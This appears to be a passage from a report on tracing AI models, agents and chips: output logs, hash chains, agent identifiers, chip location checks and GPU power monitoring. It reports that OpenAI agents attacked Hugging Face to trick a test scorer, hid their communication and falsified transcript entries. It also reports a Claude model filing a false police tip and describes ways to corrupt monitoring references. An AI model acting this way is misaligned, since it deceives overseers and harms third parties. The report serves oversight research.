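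Bin Adil and Aamir drew on this dispute in designing their own tool. They consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage test can make, so their tool reports a match only when its estimated probability is at least 90 percent and shows each score next to the range for unrelated models. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models and the wrong parents. That is encouraging, but a test with a true false positive rate of nearly 3 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no false matches in that many comparisons.

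### Leaked and stolen weights

A company whose secret weights have leaked could use the same methods to compare its weights with a suspected copy, provided that the copy turns up somewhere, as it did when a thief published Miqu. Searching for a copy is fairly cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each would cost about $30 in computing, excluding downloads. Hugging Face had about 442,000 text-generation models in November 2026, so checking them all at that price would cost roughly $13,000.

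If the thief offers the model as an online service, the company can examine only the model's answers. It can compare them with its own model's answers, or search them for traces of training order using its private training records. These tests are easier to evade, because the thief can rewrite the answers, refuse suspicious questions or block the tester's account.

If the thief runs the model only on private computers, the company has no weights or outputs to test. A criminal group could use a stolen model to plan attacks, or a foreign government could study it, without showing its outputs to anyone else. A lineage test can confirm a suspicion about a particular model, but it cannot reveal how many other copies exist or where they are. To detect a theft in the first place, the company would need other evidence, such as records of who had access to the weights and when large files left its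 network.

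## Logs and identifiers for AI services and agents

Access records of that kind are logs, which are event records that an operator keeps on its own systems. Like a manifest or a model card, a log is separate from the object it describes, but unlike them, it doesn't travel with the object. A screenshot of an AI-generated picture lacks the manifest, but the provider's log is unaffected. But outsiders depend on the operator to record an event, keep the entry and disclose it.

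### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Output logging is an alternative to watermarking in which a provider stores everything its model writes, often with the time and the user's account, and searches it later. Puccetti explains that a passage counts as AI-generated if its similarity to any stored text exceeds a threshold, which the provider chooses by experiment so that human writing rarely matches. A match can also identify the user's account, which Anthropic's text watermark cannot do.

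A provider could save space by storing codes computed from the text, but the type of code limits what a search can find. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies. Hashing every run of eight words can also find edited copies. A 200-word passage has 193 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters only eight of them. But changing every eighth word, 25 in all, alters every run.

Comparing the texts' overall similarity works better against paraphrasing. Researchers developed output logging partly as a backup for watermarks that paraphrasing had damaged. Puccetti rates output logging the most resilient to editing of the five methods in the study. Its performance on a passage of about 200 words drops only after someone changes a large share of the words, though less than half. Logging works poorly on passages shorter than about 30 to 50 words, many of which also occur in unrelated texts.

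As with content fingerprints, false matches become more likely as the store grows. If a human-written passage has a probability *q* of matching any one stored text, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* texts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With a *q* of 1 in 10 billion, the chance is about 10 percent for a billion stored texts and 63 percent for 10 billion. The provider therefore has to tighten the threshold as it stores more texts, which makes the search miss more paraphrases.

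Storage is a burden, but a large company could probably manage it. A service that wrote a billion responses a day, at two kilobytes each, would add 730 terabytes a year. Privacy is a harder problem. Puccetti warns that storing every output would prevent users from exercising their right to deletion under the EU's data protection law. But if the provider honors deletion requests, a user who wants to hide their use of AI can have the conversation deleted.

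Outsiders also need a way to search the logs. A provider can answer queries itself or share the whole database, but sharing it is difficult for a busy service and exposes users' conversations. Guan and colleagues add that investigators may need cooperation from companies in several jurisdictions, and that no provider has a log of what people generate with open models on their own computers. Searching logs suits settings where the person checking already controls the log. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read.

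### What a hash chain can expose

An operator that keeps its own log could alter it after something goes wrong. A hash-chained log makes alterations easier to detect because each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Suppose an AI agent visits a website on someone's behalf and its operator logs three actions. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Action | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
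|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the page | None | 4c1 |
| 2 | Submitted a form | 4c1 | 9e7 |
| 3 | Closed the page | 9e7 | b20 |

If the operator later changes entry 2 to "Read a form", the entry's hash changes, but entry 3 still contains 9e7. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The operator could rewrite entry 3 to match, but then its hash would no longer be b20, and an auditor who had received b20 earlier would notice. If nobody outside the company holds a recent hash, the operator can rebuild the whole chain undetected.

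Now suppose the software never recorded the form. The log contains only "Opened the page" and "Closed the page", the last entry includes 4c1, and every hash is correct, so the chain doesn't reveal the omission. It also can't reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it. The workload records that data centers keep have the same limits. To find a missing or false entry, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the website's record of the form.

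### How a website recognizes an agent

Programs that visit websites usually send a short description of themselves, such as a crawler's name, which any program can copy. A signed identifier is harder to fake, because the agent's operator signs each request and the site can check the signature. If the signature covers the site's address and the time, nobody can reuse it on another site or much later. Like the signature on an AI picture, this signature identifies the operator but not necessarily the operator's customer, and an agent can leave it out.

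A site can also gather behavioral evidence without the agent's cooperation, such as the timing of requests and the network they come from. But this evidence is less certain because different companies' agents may use the same software or rented computers.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler on sites that had blocked its declared ones. Cloudflare identified the undeclared requests using machine learning and network signals, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), which summarizes Cloudflare's post, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, across tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, between 11 and 23 percent of Perplexity's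 requests were undeclared.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service for AI agents that Perplexity said it used only occasionally. According to The Verge Today, Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million daily requests were unrelated BrowserBase traffic. It also argued that its agents fetch pages only to answer a user's specific request, unlike a crawler that collects pages in advance.

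Behavioral evidence does have the weakness raised in the first objection, since requests from many BrowserBase customers could look alike. BrowserBase's customer records might show who sent each request, but website owners can't inspect them. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute, because a month earlier it had begun letting sites charge AI companies for crawling. Signed identifiers would not have settled the dispute, since they could confirm which requests Perplexity acknowledged but not who sent the unsigned ones.

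### What outsiders noticed in 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that automated monitoring flagged the break-in and that the company used AI tools to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The pattern of activity suggested an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face could not tell which model the system used or whether that model was open-weight.

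OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20 by comparing records, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

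Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The main attack began on July 11, and it took nine days to discover who was responsible. There had been earlier signs. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, traces the agents' unauthorized message board to May. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, but the agents found a new way to communicate within days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

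The people affected in Philadelphia didn't notice that an AI agent was involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) draws on a report that Anthropic published on October 9 about its models' unintended actions on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.

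The model sent the tip on July 18. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police criticized Anthropic for what they called a two-month delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

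The website had therefore recorded the event, but apparently nothing in the record connected it to Anthropic. A signed identifier could have made that connection immediately, if the agent had sent one and the site had checked it. A text watermark would have been little use, because the tip was only about 30 words long and Anthropic had not yet begun watermarking Claude's text.

| Case | Evidence outsiders had | How they learned who was responsible | Time taken |
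|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 2025 | Network patterns | Cloudflare's analysis, which Perplexity disputes | Not settled |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A log of over 17,000 actions | Comparison with OpenAI's records | 9 days from the main attack |
| Philadelphia police, 2026 | A tip marked as spam | Notice from Anthropic | 81 days |

### What the companies' own records revealed

Hugging Face's log showed what the agents did there, but the agents' reasons were in OpenAI's records. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to examine those records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days at OpenAI, the three investigators analyzed about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

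METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and their reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers, as an outsider might have assumed. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The transcripts also show that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assignment.

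These records had gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had also falsified entries about what they did. METR found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries as faithfully as the true ones. By contrast, in a separate set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no attempts by Claude to conceal evidence.

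Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The agents doing the analysis made errors, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can have a record of an incident and still not find it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests before disclosing on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search covered far more records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The false homicide tip was already 12 days old when Anthropic announced the first review, which probably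 missed it because the tip came from a different kind of test.

OpenAI also set the terms for access to its records. It chose the period METR could investigate, which excluded the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

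The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. But investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be tactful. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions in the report.

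## Tracking chips and checking what they compute

Outsiders can learn from an AI company's logs only what the company recorded and agrees to share. The paperwork for AI chips has a similar weakness. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. To enforce the rules, it has to know where chips go after the sale, even when the buyer has good reason to lie. A government that wants to limit how others train AI has a harder task, because it also needs to know what the chips are computing.

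### Paperwork that smugglers can falsify

Chip designers such as Nvidia often don't sell directly to the company that will use the chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who explains that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. The sales leave invoices, lists of serial numbers and statements about who will use the chips and where, all of which are attached records. A smuggler can falsify these records from the start, or can deliver the chips as recorded and move them a month later.

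Shell companies make false paperwork look ordinary. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how chips are sold to shell companies in countries that the export controls don't cover, and smugglers then ship them elsewhere. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. C4ADS (2026) analyzes trade and corporate records and traces other routes to China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia.

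US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. According to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, smugglers look for the devices and remove them before sending the chips on. A tracker in a box can be removed much like metadata in a picture file, because neither is part of the thing it accompanies.

Tavenner quotes an estimate, without naming its source, that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and says this equals the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum for the total. The research groups Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the total, but these depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. For example,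 if investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips, the total is 100,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden and 500,000 if nine-tenths is hidden.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some visits to buyers. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS also require companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would make honest companies' records more complete and gaps easier to notice, but a smuggler could omit the last transfer.

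### What a signal's delay can prove

Location verification by signal delay uses a physical limit instead of the owner's statement. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has made the journey twice, so the distance *d* in kilometers satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t*.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to that limit. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to answer.

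A cheater can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but a reply in 30 could come from Shenzhen or from Singapore over a slow connection. Using servers in several cities narrows the location, because each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server and the chip must be within all of them.

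Timing alone would be easy to cheat, because the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for the chip. The chip must therefore also prove its identity, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. For example, the server can send a new random number each time, and the chip can sign it with a secret key stored inside. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and a computer without the key can't produce it.

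This method combines a physical limit with a record. The delay shows how far away the holder of the key can be, and the manufacturer's list shows which chip the key belongs to. Both must be reliable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the key as the main security problem because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The smuggler would put a copy of the key in the computer in Singapore, and every reply would arrive on time with a valid signature.

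Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes replacing the key with a natural trace, identifying a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, from characteristics of its hardware. In small tests, the method recognized up to 100 percent of previously seen GPUs, but an export control system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

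Transformer points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the idea, says the delay method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round trip. This is accurate enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but not to identify the building.

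### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares ways to locate exported chips. Its researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay measurements and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation were not secure enough, and some had other faults.

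The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in any scenario. CSET still recommends combining delay measurements with a small number of inspections.

Inspections can be cheap if a sample is enough. Suppose a share *m* of a buyer's chips has gone missing and an inspector asks to see *n* chips, chosen at random from the sales records. The chance that at least one of them is missing is about

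1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of a buyer's chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of discovering it. But the inspection covers only one buyer on one day, while a server can repeat a delay measurement every hour on every connected chip.

Delay measurements need to be backed by inspections because a chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, in storage, on an isolated network or smuggled to Shenzhen. Suppose the system covers a million chips, of which 10,000 are silent for innocent reasons and 1,000 because smugglers have disconnected them. Only one in 11 silent chips would be smuggled. A cluster of 500 silent chips from the same reseller would be a much better lead than a single silent chip.

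CSET concludes that the system's cost would be feasible but "non-trivial". Transformer cites a much lower estimate from earlier research, perhaps under $1 million, but that covers only updating the chips' built-in software. Running the servers, keeping the records current and following up leads would add to the cost.

The government's money would buy leads and raise smugglers' costs. CSET expects the extra cost to deter some smuggling but thinks no one can know how much. It also thinks the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers. A chip designer that ran them would be checking up on its own customers.

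### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks mandatory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The department would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition of a mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that the audits need to be random or at very short notice,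 as in nuclear inspections, or the buyer can prepare for them. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected to building kill switches or backdoors into its chips because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a good argument against a remote off switch, but the bill doesn't require one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It adds that on-site audits would accommodate data centers that stay offline.

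In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the requirements were feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account.

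Other evidence also suggests that the method is feasible. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, judges location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But it is still fair to call these methods "untested" against smugglers. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the number supposedly smuggled in two years, and until now their owners have used it by choice.

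On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refuse. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so they can't help with most of the chips smuggled in earlier years.

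Other critics think the bill aims at the wrong problem or burdens the wrong people. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, says the wider set of new US rules risks "vilifying an entire region", though his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objects to the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains.

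The bill was close to passing but not yet law in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the Commerce Department might accept inventory software, a method that failed CSET's security test.

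### A chip in the right place can do the wrong work

Instead of smuggling a chip, a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, and that chip will pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator might verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what for. Measuring signal delay helps verify only the chip's location.

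US rules that took effect in November 2026 govern who may use the chips remotely. Cloud companies can enforce such rules by checking customers' identities, but a shell company can rent a chip as easily as it can buy one. Checking what a chip is used for is harder still and so far is mostly a research topic. Much of the research concerns possible treaties in which states would agree to limit the training of powerful models and would need evidence that the others were complying.

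*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that the operator's declared workloads, the computing jobs it admits to running, happened as described. The inspector also has to confirm that the operator ran nothing else, in either known or secret data centers. The study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it excludes small projects.

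### Adding up the chip-hours

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspector can verify jobs that used 6.5 million, 700,000 remain unexplained. If a prohibited training run needs 5 million, the operator can't have hidden one there that month. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

The method is weaker across many sites. Eight such data centers would together have 5.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the prohibited run if their operators could split the training across sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make that easier, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. An operator can also exaggerate how many chip-hours a job used. For example, it could declare 1,000 for a job that needs only 600 with efficient software, and use the other 400 for something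 else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how many chip-hours a job needs when run efficiently as an open research problem.

To verify that a declared training job happened, an inspector can repeat parts of it. The operator keeps its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspector picks some of the intervals between copies at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from the copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the copy at the end. By the same formula used for missing chips, if the operator has faked 1 percent of the intervals, repeating 300 of them gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, provided that a faked interval never passes the comparison.

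That proviso is a problem because nobody yet has dependable tests for code and data designed to fool such a check. The inspector also needs somewhere to run the check. The operator won't send its model to a rival's data center, and the inspector can't trust the operator's, so both sides would need a cluster that they have secured together, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could also monitor the network. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. An inspector could install devices that copy the traffic between chips and check whether it fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues think such devices could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

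A cruder approach is to limit the traffic physically. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would produce 200 gigabytes of updates in one training step, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte a second. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. The limit requires no access to the operator's code, but methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would weaken it.

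Operators can also keep hash-chained logs of their workloads, but these don't reveal jobs that nobody logged. Measurements from outside the software are useful because they depend less on the operator's cooperation. For example, a chip draws electricity even when nobody logs the job.

### Listening to a GPU's power cable

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200. A sensor clamped around the GPU's power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second without touching the wire inside. The recordings total 23.4 hours and include idle time, inference (running a finished model) and training.

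Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on labeled examples of model training and other work. Two studies that Kimpson cites reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but both did worse when the operator disguised training in certain ways the classifier hadn't seen. In the worst case, detection fell to 43 percent. These classifiers depend on the inspector anticipating how the operator will disguise training.

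Kimpson instead fitted a model only to permitted work. The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, based on the frequencies in the current and how it rose and fell. It then used an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to isolate each window. Unusual windows take fewer divisions and get higher scores. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5 percent of the windows in a second set of recordings of permitted work. Windows that scored above the threshold counted as undeclared work.

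The tests covered five ways of disguising training on a GPU: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of the training steps, padding the steps, and training at reduced power. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows with prohibited training, although it had been given no examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the GPU was generating text and 0.1 percent of idle windows.

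For continuous monitoring, Kimpson raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. This rule caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm shows only that the GPU was doing something its operator hadn't declared. Ordinary scientific computing set off the alarm almost continuously, and so did a training program that discarded every update and never produced a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but doesn't prove a violation.

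### When the reference recording is wrong

The method's reliability depends on the quality of its recordings of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson tested what happens when the recordings are incomplete or corrupt.

| What the reference contained | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted work | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
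| Only text generation | Alarm already on when most episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but not to fit the model | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Some training mixed into the threshold recordings | Best-disguised run missed completely | Fewer flags than before |

The second row is an obvious failure because an inspector would soon ask why an idle GPU kept setting off the alarm. In the last two rows, the monitor raises no alarm during permitted work, as a good monitor would, but it also raises none during hidden training.

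A small amount of training can corrupt the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, so training made up just over 5 percent of the total. Because the threshold is the score that 5 percent of the windows exceed, it rose to the level of the training windows, and hidden training no longer stood out. Adding training to the recordings used to fit the monitor's model also kept later training from being detected. When training that updated all of a model's weights made up 7 percent of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind.

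An inspector can test a monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of openly run training. It would not have exposed the failure in the last row, where the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the best-disguised run. The test therefore has to resemble what a careful cheater would do, which brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid.

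Kimpson advises inspectors to watch the reference being made and to make sure it covers several days. In a rougher check, a reference covering only a few minutes of one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the text-generation windows from other days.

### From one GPU to a data center

The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, which fit easily on one GPU. Companies train leading models on thousands of GPUs at once, and nobody has shown that a sensor on a real cluster would detect equally clear differences. In a related simulation, Kimpson and colleagues detected training hidden in a data center's total power use, but the power data was artificial.

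Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden at that scale. One alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 GPUs would be more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be much higher, because the GPU was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It generated text for less than half an hour without an alarm, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour per GPU.

A commercial data center also does far more varied work than this GPU did. It may run dozens of models with long and short prompts, and its customers may change their software every day. Every kind of work would have to be in the reference. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the monitor flagged every window of it. Kimpson didn't test how well the method works as more kinds of work are added to the reference.

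The operator in the experiment also didn't adjust its disguises in response to the detector, and the tests left out the disguise that had done most harm to earlier classifiers. The operator couldn't tamper with the sensor, whereas the operator of a real data center controls the building, the wiring and the staff. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that engineers still have to develop. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until research has progressed much further, so they would add whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Those are ready sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

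### How far chips resemble content

Chips are easier to trace than pictures because nobody can copy a chip. If records show that a company bought 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,000, the other 1,000 are somewhere else. Counting doesn't work this way for pictures, because people can make any number of copies while the original stays where it is. If a chip's paperwork is lost, an inspector can still open the server and read the chip's serial number.

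Advanced chips also come from fewer places than generated pictures, which anyone with a laptop can make. CSIS reports that one company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring this narrow supply chain is more promising than searching for secret data centers. An inspector could count new chips as they leave the factory, but the count doesn't help much if the manufacturer is wrong about who is buying them. CSIS also cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

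Checking a chip's location by signal timing has another advantage over watermarks, which a skilled forger can remove or copy. The check relies on the speed of light, and no signal can travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back in 10 milliseconds. An attacker can still defeat it by extracting the chip's secret identity key. A camera's signing key has the same weakness, since both keys must stay secret inside a device whose owner may want to extract them.

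New rules are hard to apply to chips already in use, just as they are to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A law can require a location check in next year's chips, but smugglers won't install the software for it on chips they already have. Smuggled chips will matter less each year as they wear out and become obsolete, whereas downloaded model files don't degrade.

Inspectors also need the host government's permission to enter a data center in another country, whereas fact-checkers can examine a published picture without asking its creator. Refusing permission would look suspicious under a treaty that provided for inspections, but no such treaty limits AI training today.

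The comparison fails completely once the computing is finished. A training run may need thousands of scarce chips in a building that inspectors can find, but it produces a file of weights. Anyone who has that file can copy it in minutes and run it on far fewer machines. Lineage tests can connect a copy to the original only if that copy is found, and counting chips doesn't reveal who has the other copies.
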